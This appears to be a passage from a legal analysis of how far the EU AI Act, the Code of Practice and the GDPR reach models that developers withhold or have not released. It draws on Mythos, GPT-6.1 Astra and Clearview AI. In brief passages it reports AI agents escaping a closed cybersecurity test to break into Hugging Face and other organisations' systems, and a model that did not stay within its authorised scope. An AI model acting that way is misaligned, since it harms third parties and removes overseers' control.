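| Either | A firm in Milan ignores the licence and sells an app containing the model | The firm in Milan |
| Either | A student in Milan runs the model at home | Nobody |

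A clear exclusion can leave the duties with a company that cannot perform them. The Texan firm would have to publish a summary of training content it has never seen and keep technical documentation for a training run that someone else carried out. If the model were a systemic-risk model, the firm would also have to evaluate it and manage its risks. It could run the tests, at some expense, but it could not reconstruct the training data. A sensible firm would therefore keep its app out of the Union, as the original developer presumably wanted.

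The Guidelines do not require technical barriers, so a sentence in the licence excluding the Union may be enough. That is generous to open-weight developers, whose models anyone can copy once they are online. If the developer then advertised to customers in Berlin, the exclusion would no longer be unequivocal and the developer would get no benefit from it. The answer is less clear if the developer merely knows that thousands of Europeans are ignoring the licence. Tolerating copies is weak evidence that the developer intends the model for the Union.

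According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the White House restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and later eased the restrictions. This was the clearest exclusion of 2026. Under the AI Act, a developer has not supplied a model in the Union if nobody there can obtain it, whether the company or its government keeps it out. A restriction that began after a European launch would be different, because suspending access does not undo the launch.

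### Mythos Preview and the Commission

Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 belongs to the second kind of withholding. Press reports name no organisation based in the Union among the first users, although they name only some of the partners. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* mentions only one foreign body, Britain's AI Security Institute. A month after the launch, European regulators, banks and security specialists still lacked full access, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

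The location of the partners matters more than their number. Giving Mythos Preview to a single bank in Frankfurt to find vulnerabilities in its software would probably have placed the model on the Union market. Anthropic seems to have chosen partners outside the Union, so the ordinary reading is that it had not placed the model on that market.

An American partner could still have brought the model onto the EU market by selling Europeans a security service built on it, unless Anthropic's contract clearly ruled this out. Selling them software that the model had repaired would not have brought the model onto that market.

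The Commission never conceded that Mythos Preview was outside its authority. On 7 May, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had to be transparent and was obliged to give the Commission assurances and reduce the risks connected with its services. He added that access was not really the issue, because the EU had adopted laws to deal with such risks, meaning the AI Act and its cybersecurity legislation. But he did not identify an article that applied to a model nobody in the Union could use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was more careful in July, when she said in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, which ties the duty to a release.

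In practice, the Commission negotiated for access to the models. tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reports that it had met Anthropic four or five times by 11 May, when Regnier contrasted the company with OpenAI, which was offering access to its new model without being pressed. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that it had also told the Commission it needed the American government's permission. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Business Standard reports that the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

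The Commission waited about five months from the first preview, even though Anthropic had a European business to protect throughout these talks. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which has no European customers to lose, could decline the first meeting.

### A withheld version of a released model

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra raises a different problem, because it may not be a separate model from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing the WSJ, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but access to one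 version does not create a right to access the next.

If GPT-6 Astra is on the Union market and OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra by training it further, as the version number suggests, the two would share a lifecycle and count as one model under the Guidelines. OpenAI would then have to assess and reduce the risks of the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra too. The exclusion for research and testing would not apply, because the model would already be on the market.

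OpenAI could object that the Commission defined the lifecycle broadly to spare developers from repeating paperwork with every update, not to bring laboratory experiments under supervision. This objection has some force for a version that a few researchers test for a week, but less for one that the company nearly released.

If OpenAI started GPT-6.1 Astra with a new pre-training run, it is a separate model, and its treatment under the Act depends on the company's plans. As long as OpenAI intended to launch it in the Union, it was training the model with a view to the market and would have had to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model. The Act does not explain how to treat that model once the developer cancels the launch. On the ordinary reading, the model duties no longer apply, so the Commission would lose its authority over the model because the developer had found it too dangerous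 to release.

A developer can use a withheld model to produce the models it releases. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but did not release it with the rest of the family, and described it as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models. The Commission's example of internal use that is essential to a product or service is therefore more likely to cover companies with products than a laboratory without any. Meta could argue that Behemoth is not essential, because the smaller models run without it.

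This would matter little if internal models were barely better than public ones. In May 2026, METR estimated that internal models were about two months ahead on average, but a lead measured in calendar time does not show how much more those models could do. The average also obscures long delays, such as OpenAI's with GPT-4. The lead stays short only because companies keep releasing models. A laboratory that releases nothing could be two months ahead of the market or two years behind it, and European officials would have no public model from which to estimate its position.

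### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* addresses a model's development and internal use in more detail than the Act's articles do. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security, which is for providers of systemic-risk models. Several of the chapter's commitments concern work done before a release or internally.

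| Part of the chapter | What the signatory undertakes |
|---|---|
| Measure 1.2 | Assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, with lighter tests at set points (for example when compute or user access increases) and a full assessment before release at the latest |
| Measure 4.2 | Go on developing, supplying or using the model only if its risks are acceptable |
| Measure 7.1 | Describe in a report to the AI Office how the company has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models |
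| Measure 7.3 | Outline in the same report how the company means to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI |
| Appendix 1.3 | Consider sources of risk such as the ability to automate AI research, harmful tendencies and access to tools |
| Commitment 9 | Report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Measure 4.2 is the most demanding for a company that uses its own models. If a research agent kept exceeding its permissions and the company judged the risk unacceptable, the company would have to stop using the agent, or make it safer before using it further, even if it cancelled the launch.

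These commitments probably cover the development and internal use of a model only if it is on the Union market or on its way there. A voluntary code for showing compliance with the Act cannot create a duty for a model that the Act does not cover. The code's timetable also depends on a release, since the report to the AI Office is due when the model reaches the market. The best argument that the commitments extend to a model the company never means to release is that Measure 4.2 lists use separately from supply to the market. The drafters would have had little reason to mention use if they cared only about customers, and the automation of AI research is a danger that arises mostly inside laboratories.

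Even so, the AI Office can learn something about a developer's withheld models from the reports on its released ones, whereas a company with no models on the market sends no such reports. If OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra followed Measure 7.3, it would have outlined the company's plans for the next version and the AI tools it expected to use. Officials could then have known roughly what GPT-6.1 Astra was for before the press did.

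Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* still counted OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories in autumn 2026. Safe Superintelligence was not on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories. It had little reason to sign, because a company that is not a provider has no duties to show compliance with.

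### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Such a break-in is clearly serious enough for a provider to have to report it, but whether that duty applies to a model under test is disputed.

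That depends first on which models were involved. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the agents ran on two OpenAI models. If either was already on sale in the Union, OpenAI was its provider, and the exclusion for testing before release no longer applied. The same would apply to an experimental version that OpenAI had trained from a released model. If both came from new pre-training runs and neither had reached the market, OpenAI could rely on the exclusion.

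The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a term the Act uses for trials that someone sets up outside a laboratory to gather data. The term fits OpenAI's case badly, because OpenAI was running a closed test that failed. The AI Office might still argue that an agent loose on the internet is undergoing such testing.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays another theory, which a Commission official gave Euronews. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The attack affected Hugging Face customers in the Union, and the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, telling Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development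 and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

Scannell's argument is stronger than the official's for a model that was never on the market. An impact on the market may help to show that a model poses a systemic risk, but a company does not supply a product by losing control of it. Legislators who worry about viruses escaping from laboratories write rules for those laboratories, and the Act has no such rules for AI laboratories. If a model is already on the market, the provider's duties apply regardless of the official's theory.

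Both companies reported the incidents, so they did not test whether the duty applied. Commission officials said on 31 July that the companies had told them before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November, Virkkunen said that the companies always have to report such incidents and had done so, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement shows that the Commission believes the duty applied. The companies' reports are weaker evidence that they agree, since both had signed the Code and had good reason to stay on good terms with officials.

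Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press rather than from the companies' reports, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November, after a first round of information requests in August, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Which models caused the incidents could determine whether the Commission has a case under the ordinary reading of the Act or only under its theory of escape.

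A laboratory that has released no model could have the same accident. If its agents broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon, its lawyers would say that the AI Act did not require it to report anything to the AI Office, and Scannell's argument would support them. The Commission might first have to find out whose agents they were, and would then have to rely on the theory of escape.

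## The AI Office demands access to an unreleased model

Suppose an engineer at the Californian company is convinced that its unreleased model could help an amateur shut down a power grid. The company has no office, customers or partners in the EU, but the engineer wants to tell European regulators. The AI Office has a reporting channel for this. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), people who work for or with model providers can send an anonymous report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

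The AI Office has two other channels, but neither would help. Its complaints tool does not cover the duties for models and requires complainants to identify themselves. A separate channel under Article 89(2) is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, and no such company exists for an unreleased model. The engineer also takes a legal risk, because Article 87 extends the Union's whistleblower protection to people who report "infringements" of the Act, and even if a company's model is dangerous, a company outside the Act may not have infringed it.

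### From a warning to an alert

Article 88 gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules for models, and the Commission assigns this work to the AI Office. National authorities cannot open their own case about the model under these rules, but they can ask the Commission to act.

Under Article 89, the AI Office may monitor compliance "by providers of general-purpose AI models", including their adherence to approved codes of practice. A company that has signed the Code of Practice therefore gives officials an additional commitment to cite. In April 2026, when Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, the Commission's spokesman pointed to the company's commitment to the Code and an obligation under it to assess and reduce risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Unlike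 Anthropic, the Californian company facing the AI Office's demand has not signed any code.

The AI Office would probably pass the engineer's evidence to its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the test for systemic risk. Neither ground mentions the market, so the panel could send an alert about the Californian model.

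The alert must include the "point of contact of the provider". The company could argue that a model without a provider cannot be the subject of a valid alert, but a court would probably not invalidate a serious warning over a requirement about contact details.

Once the AI Office has informed the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". This wording lets officials look into a danger without first alleging a breach. But the powers are in Articles 91 to 93, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows each of them directed at providers.

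| Article | What it allows | Who must respond or benefits | A company that has released nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | An alert from the scientific panel | Concerns "a general-purpose AI model" | The panel can send the alert |
| 91 | A request for documents and information | "The provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" | Can decline, on the ordinary reading |
| 92 | An evaluation, with access to the model | "The providers of the general-purpose AI model concerned" | Can refuse access, on the ordinary reading |
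| 93 | Corrective measures | "Providers" | Has no duty to carry them out |
| 94 | Procedural rights | "The providers of the general-purpose AI model" | Has to rely on general EU law |
| 101 | Fines | "Providers of general-purpose AI models" | Cannot be liable |

### The request for documents

The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", which does not bind the provider. The Commission can then use Article 91 to request the documents the provider drew up to comply with Articles 53 and 55, or other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

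The Californian company has no documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55 for the Commission to request, because the duties in those articles never applied to it. It does have test results and training logs, but the Commission could request these only as additional information, and its letter would have to explain which duty they would help it check. The company's lawyers could simply reply that their client is not a provider.

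### Can a developer be a provider without a release?

The English text of Article 3(3) gives the AI Office an argument against that reply. It defines a provider as a body "that develops" a model "or that has" one "developed and places it on the market". The words about the market most naturally belong only to the clause beginning "or that has". On this reading, a firm that develops its own model is a provider from the start, and placing the model on the market matters only for a firm that pays someone else to develop it.

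Other articles give this reading some support. Article 54 requires "providers" from outside the Union to appoint a representative before they place a model on the market, so the word can include a company that has not yet released anything. The phrase "providers placing on the market" in Article 2(1)(a) would be redundant if every provider had, by definition, already placed a model on the market.

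However, the French and German versions of the Act have the same authority as the English one and are much clearer. The French definition covers a body that "développe ou fait développer" a model and places it on the market, and the German uses "entwickelt oder entwickeln lässt" in the same position. Both phrases mean "develops or has developed", and in both versions the market condition applies to the whole phrase. The Court of Justice interprets the language versions together. The company should win this argument because the English can be read to match the French and German, while they can hardly be read the other way.

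It would also point out that the Act's articles on testing refer to "providers or prospective providers" of AI systems. If developing a system were enough to make someone a provider, there would be few prospective providers, and a student who wrote an AI program for homework and deleted it the next day would have been a provider.

Even if the AI Office won the grammatical argument that a developer can be a provider without placing a model on the market, the Act would not cover that developer, because it applies to providers *placing* models on the market. The Office would still have to show that the developer had supplied a model to someone in the Union, or persuade a court to treat internal use as placement.

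### Asking questions to establish jurisdiction

The AI Office might therefore send a shorter letter asking whether anyone in the Union has used the model and whether the company has contracts with European firms. The answers might reveal an undisclosed free trial in the Netherlands, which would make the company a provider after all.

Officials have a decent argument that Article 91 allows these questions. Only the company knows the answers, and a regulator cannot do its job if it has to accept each company's own view of whether the law applies. But Article 91 permits information requests to assess "compliance of the provider", which presupposes that there is a provider. The company can therefore argue that it doesn't have to answer the Commission at all, even to say no.

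EU competition law avoids this difficulty by using a broader word. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs investigations into cartels and abuses of market power, lets the Commission question "undertakings", meaning any body engaged in economic activity. The Commission does not have to suspect the undertaking of anything, and it routinely questions the customers and competitors of the firm under investigation. It can collect the facts before deciding whether anyone has broken the law. Article 17 also allows it to question a whole industry when there are signs that competition is not working properly. The AI Act has no comparable inquiry for models, and it uses "provider" both for companies that must answer questions and for those that must carry out the duties.

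In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission request for information because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The AI Office could expect the same objection if it wrote to every laboratory it knew of with no reason to think that a particular model had reached the Union.

The AI Office can ask informally, but a company that doesn't answer would be hard to punish. The Commission could treat the refusal as an infringement only if it later proved from another source that the model had been on the Union market all along. The same applies to a false answer, since Article 101 penalises incorrect information only when it comes from a provider.

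A company that is certain it has placed no model on the EU market can therefore ignore the letter. One with a few accounts in Paris, or a sales team that often offers trials, would be taking a risk by doing so. Most lawyers would probably advise sending a short, accurate reply stating that the company does not accept the Commission's authority.

### Access to the model itself

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check the provider's compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from a model classified as posing them, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The engineer's warning fits the second reason. The AI Office must consult the Board first, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

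The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". With an API, the experts could give the model a simulated power grid and test whether it could shut the grid down. Source code might show how the company trained the model and what monitoring it built. The wording probably also covers examining the model's parameters on the company's own computers.

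*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported when these powers took effect that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The provision on investigating systemic risk partly supports this, because it does not mention the market, but the duty to give access falls on the model's "providers". Officials could therefore insist on testing a new version of a model already on sale, if the two versions count as one model. They might also succeed against a company about to launch, but the Californian company can refuse.

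The AI Office could evaluate the model without access to it by having its experts write an assessment from the engineer's documents. This would be a poor substitute for testing the model, especially if the company disputed that the documents were genuine.

### Measures that assume a release

Article 93 lets the Commission request that providers comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. A recall returns a system to its provider or disables it after deployers have received it, while a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from being made available. If the same meanings apply to models, neither measure affects a model that exists only in one laboratory. A restriction on supplying the model would not change the company's current conduct,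 because the company is not supplying it.

A request to reduce the risk could matter much more. The Commission might ask the company to improve its security, let fewer employees use the model or disconnect it from the internet. But the Commission can request these measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a company that can refuse access can usually prevent such a request too.

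Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. That is plausible for a business that depends on an AI product, and would also be true of a laboratory that relied on its research agent. But Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission stop a developer from using its own model, so officials would have to present such a ban as a way of reducing risk.

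### The company's procedural rights

If the Commission proceeds, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Union's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, they must give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. A company that denies being a provider might have trouble claiming these rights, but EU law gives everyone a right to be heard before an unfavourable decision. The company could also ask the EU courts to annul any binding decision addressed to it, but not a letter that only invited it to talk.

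The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on how it conducts evaluations, chooses experts and protects companies' rights in proceedings over fines. A committee of the member states must examine these rules before the Commission adopts them. The rules can set deadlines and govern access to files, but they cannot extend the Commission's powers to companies that are not providers.

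### Nobody to write to in the Union

Article 54 requires a company from outside the Union that sells models in Europe to have an authorised representative in the Union. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office can contact the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" and can demand the documents from it.

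The representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaching its duties, and it must immediately tell the AI Office why. If a representative resigned over a developer's poor security, officials would have a good reason to send a request under Article 91.

The Californian company never had to appoint a representative, because it never prepared to place a model on the market. A developer that sells one model and withholds another is easier to contact because it has a representative. The mandate covers "all issues related to ensuring compliance" with the Act, so the representative should be able to receive questions about the withheld model. But the representative is unlikely to have documents about that model, since the duty to keep them begins when a model is released.

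### A maximum fine of €15 million

If the AI Office finds the Dutch trial, which makes the company a provider, and the company still refuses access, the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover in the preceding year | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
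|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €15 million |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so if the Act applied to it, the maximum fine would be €15 million, or about $17 million at $1.15 to the euro. The press estimates its total funding at $7 billion to $8 billion, so the fine would be roughly a quarter of one per cent of what it has raised. If the company kept $3.5 billion in deposits that paid 4 per cent a year, the interest would equal the fine in about six weeks.

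The Commission might be able to impose more than one fine, because Article 101 lists four grounds and does not specify whether the maximum applies to each separately. The grounds are breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a corrective measure and refusing access. Four fines of €15 million would total about $69 million, still only around 1 per cent of the lower estimate of Safe Superintelligence's funding.

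Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that refuses access, because the amount owed would grow until it complied. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, but does not authorise one. The Commission could perhaps send a new request after each refusal and fine the company again, but the courts would expect the total to be proportionate.

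The size of a fine depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that refused access because its lawyers had told it that it was not a provider would have a weak argument that it was not negligent, because the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, that a lawyer's mistaken advice does not excuse a company from a fine. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

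All of this assumes that the Commission could collect the money, which is doubtful if the company has no assets in Europe.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers over model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

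Mondaq describes two sets of requests for information. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered their security, their use of independent evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Borak reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

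Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not write to every provider. Virkkunen explained to Euractiv that officials had already been in close contact with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

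The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which might mislead a company used to competition law. Under competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Mondaq therefore treats the requests to model providers as binding.

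In October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that the requests did not mean anyone had broken the law. In the same period, Virkkunen defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, but that helps the AI Office only once the model has a provider. The further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November concerned incidents, and both companies have models on the market.

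These accounts describe requests and replies, but no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. They also don't indicate that the Commission has written to a laboratory that hasn't released a model. The letters about training data are unlikely to have gone to such a laboratory, because a company owes a public summary of that data only after it places a model on the market. The letters about security are harder to judge because the list of recipients is secret.

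### Supervising the company's own AI systems

The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* made it the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also developed the general-purpose model inside, including when the system and model come from different companies in the same group. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. National authorities still supervise some systems, such as those for critical infrastructure, the courts and the police, but the AI Office would normally supervise a laboratory's research agent.

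The amendments do not bring any new company under the Act. If everyone who uses the agent works in California and its output stays there, the AI Office has no duties to enforce. But if the company gave ten researchers in Paris access to the agent, and so put the system into service in the Union, the AI Office could supervise the agent even if the model inside it had never been placed on the market.

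| | Models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | A provider's own AI systems (Articles 75a to 75c) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | By request | By simple request, which the company may decline, or by binding decision |
| Access | API, source code or other technical means | An order to give access to the system and explain it |
| Inspecting premises | No power in these articles | Business premises in the Union, with police help if necessary |
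| Questioning staff | No power in these articles | During an inspection |
| Daily penalties | Mentioned but not authorised | Up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover |

Officials could enter the Paris office, copy files and ask the ten researchers what the agent does, with a judge's permission where French law requires it. The servers would remain in California, but the AI Office could order the company to give it access to the agent and to preserve its records. The AI Office can use some of these powers before it opens a formal investigation.

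Officials may look for only a few things, because the rules for systems require little of a research agent. They could check that the company supports its staff's AI literacy and does not use the agent for a prohibited practice. They may be tempted to use such a check to find out how dangerous the model is. The amendments restrict the use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules for models. Officials who found evidence of a free trial could therefore probably use it to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

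However, officials could not use an inspection as a pretext, because they have to tell the company the inspection's subject and purpose. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled competition inspections because the Commission had briefed its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint that its decision did not cover. If officials who had just read the engineer's warning about power grids carried out an inspection supposedly about AI literacy, the company could challenge it on the same ground.

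If the company cancelled the Paris accounts and people there used only the agent's output, it would again be unclear whether the company counts as a "provider". The AI Office supervises a deployer of such a system only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. A company that has never put the agent into service in the Union may be only its deployer, and a national authority would then have to supervise it.

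Fines for systems are also weaker when the company has no revenue. Under Article 99(6), a small or medium-sized company faces whichever limit is *lower*, the percentage of turnover or the fixed amount. The EU defines such a company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Safe Superintelligence, with somewhat more than 50 employees and no revenue, would seem to qualify despite its billions in funding, unless its investors' stakes are large enough to disqualify it. If the company had a Paris office and refused to admit inspectors, the AI Office apparently could not fine it, because the limit would be 3% of zero turnover. Daily penalties would be little better, since they also depend on income or turnover. The AI Office could still call the police to gain entry, and if it found a breach, it could charge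 the company for the cost of the investigation.

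## Union laws that apply without a release

To train its model, the Californian company copied much of the public web, including the names, photographs and forum posts of millions of people in the Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and training on it. So the company can fall under the GDPR without releasing anything, if it has one of the links to Europe that Article 3 requires. Rules on foreign investment, data centres and mergers can also affect an unreleased model, but they usually require a closer link to Europe.

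### When the GDPR applies to training

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. In *Weltimmo* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that a single representative may be enough to count as an establishment if the arrangement is stable. In *Google Spain* (2014), it held that a Spanish office that only sold advertising brought Google's American search engine under EU law, because the advertising made the search engine profitable. If ten researchers in Paris work on the model, a regulator should have little trouble linking the training in California to their office, but the link would be harder to establish for an office that only recruits staff.

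Renting servers in Finland does not by itself bring a foreign developer under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, says in its guidelines on Article 3 that a foreign company is not covered merely because it uses a data processor in the Union. The Finnish server operator still has its own duties, such as keeping the data secure and cooperating with the Finnish regulator.

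Article 3(2) of the GDPR can cover a company with no establishment in the Union if it processes the personal data of people in the Union in connection with offering them goods or services or "monitoring" their behaviour there. A laboratory that releases nothing makes no such offer, so only the monitoring ground could apply to it.

Web scraping for training is probably not monitoring. Under the Board's guidelines, collecting personal data online does not automatically count as monitoring, and regulators should consider why the company wants the data, especially whether it will analyse or profile individuals. A developer that uses forum posts to teach a model grammar and chemistry has no interest in who wrote them. A regulator could reply that the developer's crawler revisits the same profiles for years, and that the finished model may be able to describe some people by name. This argument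 would be much stronger if the developer used the model to build profiles of Europeans.

A laboratory is more exposed if it hires Europeans to produce its training data. In October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the American company behind the Outlier platform, where freelancers train AI models. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of unlawful surveillance. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the allegations include tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook that ran while people worked, and describes Scale AI as having no EU base. Tracking workers fits the word "monitoring" much better than scraping does. But such a complaint would mainly produce information about the tracking, and little about the model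 the workers were helping to train.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Regulators have already tried to enforce the GDPR against a company with no European office. Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from the web and lets police forces search them. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* explains that Clearview's software turns each face into a set of numbers and stores these with a link to the source and sometimes a location. Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to TRT World (2025).

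Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reports that Clearview responded to the Dutch regulator's decision by saying it had no place of business or customers in the Union and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. But the GDPR also covers companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union, even if they have no office or customers there. Regulators reasoned that a search result, with its photographs and links, can reveal much about how a person behaves. According to Pinsent Masons, the Dutch authority also refused to apply the GDPR's law enforcement exemption because Clearview is a private company, even if its clients are police forces.

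| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million | |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in spring 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million if the violations continue |

The fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million. The French regulator said it imposed the penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed an order to stop collecting data and delete what it held, though Fortune (2024) describes the penalty as punishment for not paying the first fine. The Dutch authority also issued four enforcement orders that in effect require Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024).

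Clearview has paid none of the fines, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, and appealed only in the United Kingdom. It won there in 2023, when a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine because Clearview served foreign law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal reversed that decision on jurisdiction, holding that automated collection and storage can count as monitoring even when another organisation does the profiling later. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, but it interprets words nearly identical to those in EU law and would help a regulator act against a laboratory that scraped profiles for someone else to analyse.

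European authorities have trouble collecting fines from Clearview because its money is in the United States. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and the New York and California statutes on recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines. The same rules would protect the Californian company, and they would also apply to fines under the AI Act.

Regulators have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the managers personally liable, although heise online's *Clearview* notes that experts disagree on whether data-protection law allows this. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives, PPC Land reports. The complaint relies on Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which allows up to a year in prison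 for some deliberate misuse of personal data. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they would have to prove an intention to profit unlawfully or cause harm. For a laboratory's founders, the practical risk would be in travelling to Europe, and even that risk is remote if web scraping doesn't count as monitoring.

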